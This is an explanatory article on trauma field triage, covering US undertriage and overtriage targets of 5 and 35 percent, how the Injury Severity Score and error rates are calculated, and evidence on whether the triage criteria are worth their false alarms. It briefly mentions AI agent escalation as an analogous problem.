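# Accepting overtriage to keep undertriage low: error targets in trauma field triage and their use for AI agent escalation

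## What field triage decides and how it can go wrong

In field triage, an ambulance crew at the scene of an injury decides which hospital the patient should go to. Most injured people have minor or moderate injuries that an ordinary emergency department can treat. A minority need surgeons, blood and an operating room at once, and they survive more often in a trauma center, a hospital that keeps all three ready. The crew has little time or equipment to tell which patients need a trauma center, so some mistakes are certain. Undertriage is failing to send a severely injured patient to a trauma center, and overtriage is sending a patient there who is not severely injured. Trauma systems treat undertriage as the more serious mistake, so US targets allow at most 5 percent undertriage but up to 35 percent overtriage.

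The American triage criteria date from 1976, and expert panels have revised them every five to ten years since. Newgard, Fischer and colleagues present the 2021 revision in *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients*. People who build AI agents face a similar sorting problem when they decide which actions a person should approve before the agent takes them.

### Trauma centers and their levels

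StatPearls' *EMS, Trauma Center Designation* (2023), a reference article for clinicians, distinguishes two separate processes by which a US hospital becomes a trauma center. State or regional authorities designate the hospital, using criteria that vary by state. The American College of Surgeons, a professional body, verifies it by sending a team to check that it has the staff, equipment and procedures its level requires. The hospital must pass again every three years to stay verified.

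Trauma center levels run from I, the most comprehensive, to V, although the American College of Surgeons verifies only the top three. Its *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires a Level I center for adults to treat at least 1,200 trauma patients a year, or at least 240 with severe injuries. Level I centers must also do research, and most are university hospitals. Level II centers meet the same standards of clinical care but have no volume requirement. Level III centers treat mild to moderate injuries, and assess and stabilize patients with worse ones before transferring them. They matter most in rural areas, where the nearest Level I or II center may be far away. Level IV and V centers provide initial assessment and stabilization, often without a surgeon continuously on call, and transfer many of their patients.

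The College insists that the levels describe resources and do not rank the quality of care. That is a fair description for a patient with a broken wrist, but the quality of care for someone bleeding internally depends in large part on those resources.

### Why ambulances pass nearer hospitals

The best-known evidence that the choice of hospital affects survival comes from *A national evaluation of the effect of trauma-center care on mortality* (MacKenzie, Rivara and colleagues, 2006). The study compared patients aged 18 to 84 with moderate to severe injuries at 18 Level I trauma centers and 51 hospitals without a trauma center, across 14 American states. Because the two kinds of hospital receive different mixes of patients, the researchers weighted the data to make the groups alike on the characteristics they could observe. After that adjustment, 7.6 percent of the trauma-center patients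 died in hospital, compared with 9.5 percent of the others, a relative reduction of 20 percent. Within one year, 10.4 percent of the trauma-center patients and 13.8 percent of the others had died, a relative reduction of 25 percent.

These estimates are not very precise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 2 to 34 percent for the reduction in hospital deaths and 5 to 40 percent for the reduction in deaths within a year. Patients were also not randomly assigned to hospitals, and weighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences between them. Canadian data also suggest a benefit. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, cite a 30 percent lower risk of death in the first 48 hours for severely injured patients whom crews take directly to a trauma center. The evidence for older adults is mixed, with some studies finding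 lower mortality at the most capable centers and others finding no effect. Newgard and colleagues still recommend sending severely injured older patients to those centers until the question is settled.

In the American comparison, the difference in mortality seemed to be confined mainly to patients with more severe injuries. Sorting patients is therefore useful even when there are enough beds. A patient with a minor injury gets a longer ride to a trauma center for little or no survival benefit, and takes up the time of a team that another patient may need.

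Crews therefore follow written rules on when to drive past a closer hospital. In Ontario, a crew whose patient meets the triage criteria bypasses local hospitals if a trauma center is less than 30 minutes away, or up to 60 minutes in some circumstances. Beyond that, an air ambulance takes over if one is available and would be quicker. Under the American guideline, crews take patients who meet the high-risk criteria to the highest-level trauma center that the region's geography allows, with no fixed time limit. Both sets of rules make exceptions for patients who may not survive the trip. For instance, a crew that cannot keep a patient's airway open may stop at the closest hospital first.

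Some undertriage results from patients' distance from trauma centers, which better decisions at the scene would not change. Between 84 and 88 percent of US residents can reach a Level I or II center within an hour, but the share is substantially lower without helicopters.

### Choosing the hospital and calling the team

After the crew's decision, the receiving hospital decides whether its trauma team should meet the patient. This second decision is called trauma team activation, though the literature often uses the same terms for both. Activation usually comes in tiers, with a full team for the most worrying cases and a smaller one for the rest. A full team takes many people. At Stavanger University Hospital in Norway, it had 13 members from 2004 to 2008, and the hospital had no smaller team to call instead.

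The crew chooses the hospital using its training and experience and what it can see and measure on the spot: visible injuries, whether the patient can follow commands, blood pressure, breathing, and what happened in the crash or fall. The hospital may know even less at first, because it works from the crew's report. Bakidou, Caragounis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit*, describe how these reports are used in Scandinavia. Swedish crews report to an emergency department nurse, who decides between a full and a limited trauma team. In Norway, the report goes through the dispatch unit to a nurse coordinator, and the team is chosen based on it.

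American trauma centers write their own activation criteria, but the American College of Surgeons requires them to include eight specific criteria for the highest tier. These include a confirmed systolic blood pressure below 90 in an adult, a gunshot wound to the neck, chest or abdomen, and a score below 9 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of responsiveness that runs from 3 to 15. The eighth is the emergency physician's discretion. In at least 80 percent of highest-tier activations, the trauma surgeon must be at the bedside within 15 minutes of the patient's arrival at a Level I or II center, or within 30 minutes at a Level III center. A hospital that examined the patient thoroughly before calling the surgeon would use up much of that time, so it has good reason to act on the ambulance's report.

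Undertriage can also mean failing to activate the full trauma team for a severely injured patient, and overtriage can mean activating it for someone without severe injury. Bakidou and colleagues calculated undertriage both ways for the same Norwegian adults, whom ambulances had brought directly from the scene between 2017 and 2022, and got very different rates. Of those with severe injuries, 53.3 percent went to a hospital other than one of the country's four regional trauma centers, but only 15.5 percent arrived without a trauma team to meet them. Norway has 34 other hospitals that receive trauma patients, and these can also have a team waiting.

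The Norwegian registry does not record where the injury happened or what the crew judged, so the calculation behind the 53.3 percent counts every severely injured patient as one who should have gone to a regional center, however far away it was. Overtriage was 31.6 percent by choice of hospital and 85.4 percent by team activation, but the first is a share of all patients without severe injury and the second is a share of all patients met by a team. An undertriage rate is close to uninterpretable unless it is clear which decision it describes. The American field guideline avoids one source of confusion by stating that it is not meant to guide trauma team responses inside the hospital.

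### Scoring severity after the fact

Measuring either kind of error requires a way to decide who was severely injured. The usual measure is the Injury Severity Score (ISS). Trained coders first grade every injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, where 1 is minor, 3 is serious, 5 is critical and 6 is currently untreatable. They assign each injury to one of six body regions and keep only the highest grade in each region. The ISS is the sum of the squares of the three highest remaining grades.

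The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation, a government health body in New South Wales, Australia, works through a patient with the following injuries.

| Body region | Injuries | Worst grade | Contribution to the ISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head or neck | Bruised brain (3), severed internal carotid artery (4) | 4 | 16 |
| Extremities | Broken thigh bone | 3 | 9 |
| Abdomen | Bleeding at the back of the abdomen | 2 | 4 |
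| Chest | Two broken ribs | 2 | none |
| Face | Broken nose | 1 | none |
| External | Abrasions | 1 | none |

The score is 16 + 9 + 4 = 29. The bruised brain adds nothing because the torn artery in the same region has a higher grade. The chest and abdomen tie for third place, so only one of them counts, adding 4. The highest possible score is 75, which requires either grade 5 injuries in three regions or a single grade 6 injury.

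Most studies define major trauma as an ISS above 15, which others write as "16 or more". A score of exactly 15 is impossible because no three squares add up to it, and it is absent from the list of possible scores in *The injury severity score* (Dehouche, 2022). One grade 4 injury is enough to meet the threshold, as are two grade 3 injuries in different regions, which give 18. The threshold goes back to a large American study of trauma outcomes, which associated scores above 15 with a risk of death of at least 10 percent.

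Of the objections to the ISS as a measure of need, the most important here is that nobody can calculate it at the roadside. Under the Australian rules, a coder may grade an injury only if a radiology report, an operation report or an autopsy verifies it, and a note that says "possible" or "rule out" does not count. *Analysis of risk factors in thoracic trauma patients*, a study of severe chest injuries, concludes that the score is no use as a triage tool. The score can fail even afterwards, because a patient may die before anyone has found all the injuries. Tillmann and colleagues dealt with this by counting every death within 24 hours as a severe injury, whatever the recorded score. The crew therefore has to guess how severe the injuries are, and its error rate depends on a standard that the hospital can apply only hours or days later.

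### The two-by-two table

An evaluator can use a severity score to sort every past patient into one of four cells. The cell letters follow Lossius, Rehn and colleagues (2012). *Calculating trauma triage precision* uses them for trauma team activation, but they work just as well for the choice of hospital. "Flagged" means that the patient went to a trauma center or, for team activation, that the full team came. The numbers are invented, for 1,000 patients.

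| | Severe injury | No severe injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | a = 90 | b = 270 | 360 |
| Not flagged | c = 10 | d = 630 | 640 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Cell c holds the undertriaged patients and cell b the overtriaged ones. Five rates follow from the table:

- Prevalence is the share of all patients who are severely injured, (a + c) divided by the total: 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent.
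- Sensitivity is the share of severely injured patients whom the rule catches, a/(a + c): 90 of 100, or 90 percent.
- Specificity is the share of patients without severe injury whom the rule correctly leaves alone, d/(b + d): 630 of 900, or 70 percent.
- Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged patients who are severely injured, a/(a + b): 90 of 360, or 25 percent.
- The false omission rate is the share of unflagged patients who are severely injured, c/(c + d): 10 of 640, or about 1.6 percent.

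The ten missed patients are therefore 10 percent of the severely injured and 1.6 percent of the unflagged, and trauma researchers have reported both kinds of figure as undertriage. Overtriage is equally ambiguous, because the same 270 patients are 30 percent of those without severe injury and 75 percent of those flagged.

PPV and the false omission rate also change with prevalence, even when the rule's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If 300 of the 1,000 patients had severe injuries, and sensitivity and specificity stayed at 90 and 70 percent, PPV would rise from 25 to 56 percent and the false omission rate from 1.6 to 5.8 percent. Prevalence differs by about this much between real datasets. Tillmann and colleagues counted 13.2 percent of their 281,268 Ontario patients as severely injured, while 34 percent of patients in the Stavanger registry that Lossius and colleagues used had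 an ISS above 15. The registry mostly included patients because a trauma team had met them or because their injuries were already known to be substantial, so it leaves out most people with minor injuries.

Those missing people belong in cell d, the hardest of the four to count. Stavanger treats about 3,400 patients with minor injuries a year, and *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol*, a study from the same hospital, reports that staff rarely consider them in need of a trauma team. Adding 3,400 such patients to cell d of the invented table would raise specificity from 70 to 94 percent and cut the false omission rate to about 0.2 percent, without changing any triage decision. Sensitivity and PPV would not change, because neither uses cell d.

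## The targets and the reasons for making them unequal

The targets of 5 and 35 percent come from the American College of Surgeons' manual for trauma centers. The College first issued a decision scheme for ambulance crews in 1986, and the CDC, the US public health agency, lists later versions from 1990, 1993, 1999 and 2006. The 2006 version appeared in that year's edition of the manual, where the College also stated how much of each error a trauma system should accept. The College lowered the ceiling for overtriage in 2014, and the 2021 national guideline for field triage gives both figures as upper limits.

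| Document | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 manual | below 5 percent | 25 to 50 percent |
| 2014 manual | below 5 percent | 25 to 35 percent |
| 2021 national guideline | at most 5 percent | at most 35 percent |

### An agreement without a study behind it

According to *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center* (Davis, Dirks and colleagues, 2017), the American College of Surgeons wrote in 2006 that "it was generally agreed" that 25 to 50 percent overtriage was acceptable to keep undertriage below 5 percent. The College's *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient 2014* (2014) gives a range of 25 to 35 percent after the words "Most agree". Neither phrase identifies who agreed or on what evidence, and the 2014 chapter gives no reason for lowering the upper end from 50 to 35 percent.

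Davis and colleagues report that no study had validated the recommended ranges in either edition. To validate the 5 percent limit, researchers would have to show that patients do better in systems that stay below it than in systems that exceed it, and that reducing undertriage further is not worth the extra overtriage. The panel behind the 2021 guideline required statistical evidence before it added or removed any triage criterion, but it took the targets as given.

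The targets are therefore conventions set by experts. Hospitals can use them to compare themselves with one another and with their own past results. But the target alone does not show that patients in a trauma system with 7 percent undertriage are in more danger than those in a system with 4 percent.

### What each percentage counts

The target percentages have changed less than what they measure. In the 2014 manual, the 5 percent limit applies to patients with an ISS of 16 or more who went to a hospital without a trauma center. The College also offered a stricter alternative, a 1 percent limit that counts only patients who went to such a hospital and then died of potentially preventable causes.

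For overtriage, the College's example uses a much broader definition of major trauma, which includes anyone who died, stayed in the hospital for more than 48 hours, entered intensive care or went to the operating room. A patient who has surgery for a broken thigh bone and has no other injury scores only 9 on the ISS. That patient's trip to the trauma center is justified under the broad definition but needless under the ISS, so the 35 percent target is much harder to meet if a system uses the ISS for both errors.

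The denominator differs as well. In the 2014 manual, overtriage is a share of all patients whom crews took to a trauma center. Newgard and colleagues define it in the 2021 guideline as a share of patients with minor to moderate injuries. For the invented data in the previous section's table, overtriage is 75 percent by the 2014 definition, about twice the limit, and 30 percent by the 2021 definition, which is within the limit.

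According to Davis and colleagues, the 2006 manual defined undertriage and overtriage only by which hospital the patient went to. In 2014, the College added the matrix method, which extended the terms and their targets to trauma team activation. The College reasoned that the same findings should determine both whether a patient goes to a high-level center and whether the team there is activated. If the team is activated too often, crews are probably overtriaging.

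That makes sense where the ambulance service and the hospital use matching criteria. It is a weaker reason to hold both decisions to the same target. In the Norwegian data described earlier, undertriage was more than three times as high when measured by choice of hospital as when measured by team activation.

The undertriage limit carries more weight than the overtriage limit. *Under-Triage and Over-Triage Using the Field Triage Guidelines for Injured Patients* (2022), a systematic review for the guideline panel, describes undertriage below 5 percent as the commonly accepted goal and overtriage of 25 to 35 percent as a secondary one. Schellenberg, in *Trauma Team Activation*, an article for the American Association for the Surgery of Trauma, similarly reads the College's 2014 manual as defining an acceptable level of undertriage but only suggesting a typical range for overtriage.

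Writers outside the United States also use the American figures. A 2010 HealthManagement article on Scandinavian field triage uses the College's 2006 numbers as its benchmark, although it describes a sparsely populated region where moving patients takes a long time and depends on the weather. A limit that American surgeons agreed on for their own trauma systems may not suit such a region.

### What hospitals must do now

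Even in 2014, the College more clearly required hospitals to review their triage errors than to meet a numerical target. The manual marked its requirements with codes, and a hospital that failed one could receive a "criterion deficiency" when the College inspected it. One code covered the evaluation of both error rates, with undertriage below 5 percent as the "optimal goal". Another, which Davis and colleagues describe, required hospitals to identify and review possible cases of undertriage and overtriage every quarter. The overtriage range had no code of its own.

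The American College of Surgeons has since replaced that edition with its 2022 Standards, last revised in July 2025. Under Standard 7.2, every verified trauma center must have a written performance improvement plan that lists its audit filters, which are events or measurements the hospital routinely checks for signs of a problem. One required filter is the accuracy of the hospital's trauma team activation protocols ("over and under triage rates"). Standard 7.2 sets no maximum for either rate.

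The parenthesis is recent. The American College of Surgeons' *July 2025 Change Log* (2025) lists it as a clarification, not a change to the requirement. Hospitals already had to check the accuracy of their activation protocols, and the revision states explicitly that this means calculating both rates.

The College sets numerical minimums elsewhere in the same chapter. A hospital's trauma medical director must attend at least 60 percent of the meetings of the committee that reviews trauma care, and each trauma surgeon must attend at least 50 percent. The College could have set a numerical limit for undertriage too, but in Standard 7.2 it chose to require measurement instead.

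A rise in undertriage from 4 to 6 percent does not in itself breach Standard 7.2, but poor figures can still have consequences for a hospital. It must document its attempts to correct the problems it finds and tell ambulance services how accurate their triage was. The College's reviewers may also withhold verification because of factors that are not in the manual, and state authorities could add a limit.

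The American College of Surgeons released its 2026 Standards in October 2026, but the 2022 Standards remain in force until the new ones take effect in October 2027. The announcement of the 2026 Standards describes revisions that reflect current best practices and clarify several standards, and it mentions no limit on undertriage or overtriage.

### Why undertriage is the worse mistake

Trauma systems need unequal targets only because crews generally cannot reduce undertriage without increasing overtriage. Criteria loose enough to catch more severely injured patients also catch more patients who are not severely injured, so a trauma system has to decide which error it would rather accept.

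The case for preferring overtriage starts from the claim that undertriage can kill patients. Schellenberg gives the example of a patient with a stab wound to a major artery in the thigh. If a bystander presses on the wound, or the crew applies a tourniquet, the patient may lose little blood on the way to the hospital and have fairly normal vital signs. Those vital signs would not trigger a full trauma team, but the patient needs blood, trauma-trained staff and immediate access to an operating room. A hospital that was not warned will take longer to provide them.

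There is fairly strong evidence that undertriage harms patients when it affects the choice of hospital. Besides the national comparison described earlier, several studies examine undertriaged patients directly. Davis and colleagues cite a retrospective study of 1,112 patients in which those whom crews did not initially take to a trauma center had 3.8 times the odds of dying. The systematic review for the guideline panel cites a study of older adults with significant injuries, which found nearly twice as many deaths among the undertriaged in the first two to three days. Like the national comparison, these studies did not assign patients to hospitals at random.

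The evidence is weaker for trauma team activation. A 2009 study that Davis and colleagues discuss found no difference in raw 30-day mortality between undertriaged patients and others at a trauma center, but the undertriaged patients had twice the odds of death after the researchers adjusted for the ISS. Schellenberg reports that a one-year study at a single trauma center found an undertriage rate of 16 percent. Only 14 percent of those undertriaged patients were at high risk, meaning that they needed emergency surgery or a procedure to block a bleeding vessel, or died in the hospital.

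So undertriage can cause a death, but most of the cases that a hospital counts do not. The number that do depends heavily on how the hospital defines severe injury.

Another claim is that a needless trip mostly wastes money and staff time. The American College of Surgeons wrote in 2014 that overtriage has minimal adverse medical consequences for the patient but imposes excessive costs and burden on high-level trauma centers. This is hard to dispute for one patient with a sprained ankle, but the burden grows with the number of patients. Davis and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania study suggesting that trauma centers would need five times their capacity to comply with the 5 percent limit.

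The College makes an exception for disasters and mass casualty events, when overtriage can itself reduce survival and crews should minimize it. In a disaster, a surgeon examining someone with minor injuries may be keeping a dying patient waiting. The argument for tolerating overtriage therefore assumes that the trauma center has spare capacity. The 2021 guideline does not cover mass casualty events.

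Many hospitals lack that capacity even on an ordinary busy night. A full trauma center may have to divert ambulances to other hospitals, which the 2014 manual allowed at most 5 percent of the time. Some of the harm from overtriage falls on the diverted patients, who may be severely injured. A fixed limit of 35 percent applies equally to a center with empty beds and one that is close to diverting.

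These claims are good reasons to set a lower limit for undertriage than for overtriage, but they don't determine the specific limits of 5 and 35 percent. To set those, someone has to decide how many needless trips to accept to prevent one miss. Suppose looser criteria would catch five of the ten missed patients in the invented table but add 200 needless trips. That is 40 needless trips for each additional patient caught. If only 14 percent of the patients caught were at high risk, as among the undertriaged patients in the study that Schellenberg describes, it would be about 286 needless trips for each high-risk patient caught.

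Either tradeoff might be justified, depending on what the trips cost, how many of the patients would have died or suffered lasting harm, and how much of that harm a trauma center would have prevented. The College settles the question with "Most agree" and doesn't estimate any of these.

### Whether a later transfer corrects a miss

The last part of the argument is that the error of a needless trip ends when the patient arrives, whereas nobody may ever correct a miss. The claim about needless trips is mostly right, because doctors at the trauma center examine the patient, find minor injuries, treat them and send the patient home. The doctors' time is lost and the patient may be far from home, but the mistake does not continue.

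How easily a hospital can correct a miss depends on which decision was wrong. If a severely injured patient reaches a trauma center without a full team waiting, the staff can upgrade the activation. At the Fresno hospital that Davis and colleagues studied, residents had to discuss each limited-activation patient with the senior trauma surgeon, or see the patient together, within 30 minutes. This rule limits how long a mistake can last, but 30 minutes is a long time for someone bleeding internally.

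If the crew chose the wrong hospital, the patient must be transferred. Staff at the first hospital have to recognize that the patient needs more than they can offer, find a center that will accept the patient, and arrange another ambulance or a helicopter. The patient loses time even when all of this works.

Bryce and colleagues studied how often this happens, and the American College of Surgeons reports their results in *Half of Critically Injured Patients First Seen at Level III or Non-Trauma Centers* (2025). The researchers used the 2019 Nationwide Emergency Department Sample, a large set of records of American emergency visits. They included every adult with an ISS above 15 who was first seen at a Level III trauma center or a hospital with no trauma center. They counted a patient as not transferred if that hospital admitted the patient from its emergency department.

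In 84,695 of the 146,816 such visits, or 58 percent, the patient never moved on to a Level I or II center. About a third of severely injured patients in the United States start out at hospitals that are not Level I or II centers. Multiplying the two shares suggests that roughly 19 percent of the severely injured never reach a Level I or II center. Even if every transfer counts as a full correction, that is almost four times the 5 percent limit.

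Several characteristics predicted that a patient would stay:

- Being 80 or older raised the odds of not being transferred by 68 percent.
- Medicare coverage raised them by 76 percent and Medicaid coverage by 44 percent.
- Starting at a Level III center nearly tripled them.
- Starting at an urban hospital raised them more than fivefold.

The fivefold increase is in odds, so the share of patients kept rises by less than five times. If a rural hospital kept half of its severely injured patients, a comparable urban hospital with five times the odds would keep about 83 percent.

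The urban result is the most surprising because urban hospitals are usually closer to a Level I or II center, so distance cannot be the main reason that patients stay. Urban hospitals may have more specialists, and their staff may feel more confident treating severe injuries, but the records do not show why any hospital kept a patient. Marta McCrum, one of the study's authors, notes that fewer than half of the states have guidelines on which patients hospitals should transfer.

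The study is good evidence that many misses go uncorrected, but weaker evidence that they do harm, because the reported results do not compare deaths between patients who were transferred and patients who stayed. Some of those who stayed may not have needed a transfer. Avery Nathens, who directs the College's trauma quality programs and was not involved in the study, points out that the right care may often be closer to home. The sample also includes people who walked in or came by car, as well as those whom an ambulance crew misjudged.

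Undertriage is also harder to judge in older adults because the evidence is mixed on whether they benefit from the most capable centers. Some of the patients aged 80 and over who stayed may have preferred to avoid aggressive treatment, in which case the field guideline would not apply to them. Others may have had serious injuries that nobody recognized, which is the kind of error the 5 percent limit is meant to prevent. These two groups can't be distinguished using national billing and visit records.

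## How the triage criteria lower undertriage by accepting overtriage

The 2021 American guideline gives ambulance crews a list of criteria, and meeting any one of them is enough to send a patient to a trauma center. Any one criterion used alone would miss most severely injured patients. The full list misses far fewer, but each added criterion also flags some patients who turn out to have no severe injury.

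### The guideline as a rule

The American College of Surgeons' *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients 2021* presents the rule on one page. Red criteria indicate a high risk of serious injury, and yellow criteria indicate a moderate risk.

| Risk | Group | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Injury patterns | Penetrating injury to the head, neck, torso or upper limb segments; suspected skull fracture; suspected spinal injury with new loss of movement or feeling; unstable or deformed chest wall; suspected pelvic fracture; two or more suspected fractures of the upper arm or thigh bones; crushed, mangled, skinned or pulseless limb; amputation above the wrist or ankle; bleeding that needs a tourniquet or packing with continuous pressure |
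| Red | Mental status and vital signs | Inability to follow commands; fewer than 10 or more than 29 breaths a minute; respiratory distress or need for breathing support; blood oxygen below 90 percent on room air; low systolic blood pressure for the patient's age; from age 10, a heart rate higher than the systolic pressure |
| Yellow | Mechanism of injury | Ejection from a car; deep intrusion into the car or a trapped occupant; a death in the same car; an unrestrained child under 10; crash data from the vehicle that suggest severe injury; a rider thrown from a motorcycle or horse with significant impact; a pedestrian or cyclist thrown, run over or hit hard; a fall from more than 10 feet |
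| Yellow | Crew judgment | A low fall with significant head impact in a young child or older adult; anticoagulant use; suspected child abuse; special healthcare needs; pregnancy beyond 20 weeks; burns combined with other injuries |

A patient who meets any red criterion should go to the highest-level trauma center available in the region. A patient who meets only yellow criteria should also go to a trauma center if possible, but it can be a lower-level one. Overtriage based on yellow criteria alone can therefore mean a shorter trip and no extra work for a Level I center. The last line under crew judgment, "If concerned, take to a trauma center", lets a crew flag a patient who meets none of the listed criteria.

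Earlier versions had four steps, starting with vital signs, but crews get their information in a different order. A presentation by the American College of Surgeons (2022) quotes the remark "I see the wreck before I see the patient". The new layout follows the crews' order more closely. One criterion is enough to flag a patient, so the order does not affect who is flagged. However, a crew that stops at a yellow criterion without checking the red ones could choose too low a level of trauma center.

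### Joining the criteria with "or"

Newgard and colleagues report pooled accuracy figures for three of the vital-sign criteria. The underlying studies defined serious injury in different ways, including by ISS, death and the need for blood or surgery. The last row of the table is a calculation that assumes the three criteria are independent.

| Criterion | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
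| Systolic pressure below 90 | 19% | 95% |
| Fewer than 10 or more than 29 breaths a minute | 13% | 96% |
| Heart rate above systolic pressure | 37% | 85% |
| Any of the three, if independent | 56% | 78% |

The rule misses a seriously injured patient only if all three criteria do. Individually, they miss 81, 87 and 63 percent of these patients. If their errors are independent, the rule would miss about 44 percent (0.81 × 0.87 × 0.63) and catch the other 56 percent. Among patients without serious injury, it would not flag about 78 percent (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.85) and would flag the other 22 percent. If crews instead required all three criteria to be met, they would catch only about 1 percent of the seriously injured.

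In practice the criteria are not independent, because someone who is losing a lot of blood tends to have low blood pressure, a fast heart rate and fast breathing together. Two of the criteria also use the same measurement, so a patient with a systolic pressure of 85 and a heart rate of 110 meets both. Because of this overlap, the second and third criteria catch fewer new patients than the calculation assumes, and sensitivity would be between 37 and 56 percent. If the criteria also overlap among patients without serious injury, specificity would be between 78 and 85 percent.

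Adding a criterion with "or" removes nobody from the flagged group, so it can never lower sensitivity or raise specificity. Overlap with the existing criteria only affects how much sensitivity rises or specificity falls.

*Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury* (Holmberg, Mani and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect in 626 patients at six Swedish hospitals. The criteria it studied are for trauma team activation, but they work in the same way as field triage criteria. Of the 626 patients, 163 scored above 15 on the New Injury Severity Score, a variant of the ISS.

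| Criteria in use | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 physiological criteria | 44.8% | 93.3% | 70.2% |
| Those plus 10 specific injuries | 62.6% | 82.3% | 55.4% |
| Those plus 13 on mechanism and patient risk factors | 84.7% | 39.1% | 32.9% |

These percentages imply that the ten injury criteria caught 29 more severely injured patients and flagged 51 more patients without severe injury, or fewer than two false alarms per extra catch. The last 13 criteria caught another 36 severely injured patients but flagged another 200 without severe injury, raising this to between five and six false alarms per extra catch.

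### When a false alarm is worth it

Whether five or six false alarms are too many depends on how much worse a miss is. Let F be the cost of flagging a patient without severe injury, M the cost of missing a patient with one, and p the probability of severe injury in some group of patients. Flagging the group costs (1 − p) × F per patient on average, and leaving it alone costs p × M. Flagging is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

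p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm were equally harmful, crews should flag only groups in which more than half of the patients are severely injured. If a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 20 percent, and if it does 19 times as much, to 5 percent.

Sasser, Hunt and colleagues explain in *Guidelines for Field Triage of Injured Patients* that the expert panel behind the previous guideline, from 2011, considered a PPV of 20 percent for severe injury enough to put a mechanism criterion up for discussion. By the formula, that threshold is right if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, though the panel did not give this ratio itself.

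The national comparison described earlier found 1.9 fewer hospital deaths per 100 patients at trauma centers. On that estimate, accepting four needless trips for each severely injured patient caught means accepting about 210 needless trips for each hospital death avoided. The second number is much larger because most misses are not fatal and a trauma center cannot save everyone who reaches it.

The 2006 revision of the guideline is consistent with a ratio in this range. Sasser and colleagues cite a study of 11,892 patients in which the revised criteria would have flagged 1,423 fewer patients and undertriaged 78. That is about 18 fewer patients flagged for each miss, which is a good trade if a miss is 4 times as bad as an unnecessary flag, but not if it is 20 times as bad.

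### What each criterion adds

The formula should use the probability for patients whom only the new criterion would flag. A criterion can have a high PPV and still add almost nothing if other criteria already flag the same patients.

Buljo, Thorsen and Geisner (2026) come close to measuring this in *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan*. They studied 2,508 patients at Haukeland University Hospital in Bergen and counted each patient only under the highest-priority criterion they met. Norway based its national criteria for trauma team activation partly on the American field criteria.

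| Highest-priority group met | Patients | ISS above 15 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiology | 664 | 206 | 31.0% |
| Anatomical injury | 805 | 125 | 15.5% |
| Mechanism of injury | 333 | 9 | 2.7% |
| Patient factors, such as age over 60 | 256 | 33 | 12.9% |
| None | 450 | 11 | 2.4% |

Patients who met only a mechanism criterion were hardly more likely to be severely injured than patients who met no criterion. Dropping every mechanism criterion except falls from a height would have avoided 255 needless activations but missed two additional severely injured patients. Keeping those criteria makes sense only if a miss is more than about 127 times as bad as a needless activation.

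In Norway, the patient factors do not activate the trauma team on their own. If they did, the criteria would miss 2.9 percent of severely injured patients instead of 11.5 percent. They would identify 33 more of these patients but cause 223 more needless activations, almost seven for each additional patient identified, which fails the 20 percent threshold. Yet the criteria cannot meet the 5 percent limit on undertriage without at least some of these factors. The actual number of needless activations would probably be even higher, because the registry leaves out many people with minor injuries whom no trauma team met.

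A Swiss simulation shows the same conflict between setting a fixed limit on undertriage and weighing misses against needless activations. Braken, Amsler and Gross (2018), in *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU*, simulated removing the criterion for car and truck passengers from a list that their hospital had taken from Germany. Overtriage fell by 257 patients and undertriage rose by eight, so about 32 needless activations were avoided for each extra miss. The change would be worthwhile if a miss were considered less than 32 times as bad as a needless activation. But it would raise the share of severely injured patients missed from 4.6 to 7.1 percent, so a hospital with a strict limit of 5 percent would have to reject it.

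Germany largely removed mechanism criteria from its national guideline in 2023. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* compares 1,438 cases at one German trauma center before and after the change. Overtriage fell from 27.6 to 21 percent, and undertriage did not rise significantly.

The American panel kept its mechanism criteria because injury patterns and vital signs identified fewer than half of seriously injured patients in the studies it relied on. In the Norwegian data, the physiological and anatomical criteria together identified 86 percent of them. One likely reason is that the Norwegian anatomical criteria are broader and include severe chest pain and injuries to two body regions. This leaves fewer seriously injured patients for the mechanism criteria to identify, but it also produces many false alarms. The American criteria also govern the choice of hospital, where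 a mistake is harder to correct than a missed team activation. The Norwegian results are therefore a strong reason to retest the American mechanism criteria, though they do little to justify dropping them without a retest.

### From predictive value to likelihood ratios

Because PPV changes with prevalence, Newgard and colleagues' panel replaced the 20 percent threshold in 2021, mainly with a test based on the positive likelihood ratio. The ratio is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, and it measures how many times more often seriously injured patients meet a criterion than other patients do. For a systolic pressure below 90, it is 0.19 / 0.05, or 3.8.

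Multiplying the odds of serious injury among all injured patients by a criterion's likelihood ratio gives the odds for patients who meet the criterion. With a likelihood ratio of 3.8, the PPV is about 30 percent in a study where 10 percent of injured patients are seriously injured, and about 17 percent in a study where 5 percent are. The criterion would pass the 2011 threshold in the first study and fail it in the second, even though its likelihood ratio is the same in both.

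The 2021 panel required a new criterion to have a likelihood ratio of at least 2 or an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of at least 0.60. That area is the probability that a measure ranks a random seriously injured patient above a random patient who is not seriously injured, so 0.50 is no better than chance. The panel considered removing a criterion if it had no supporting evidence, or if its likelihood ratio was between 1.0 and 1.5 in several studies. It accepted individual criteria with high specificity and low sensitivity because combining them would raise sensitivity.

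Likelihood ratios make studies easier to compare, but a region needs to know its own prevalence of serious injury to decide whether a criterion is worth the false alarms. A ratio of 2 gives a PPV of 20 percent only where about 11 percent of patients are seriously injured. Where 5 percent are, the PPV is below 10 percent, and the criterion is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

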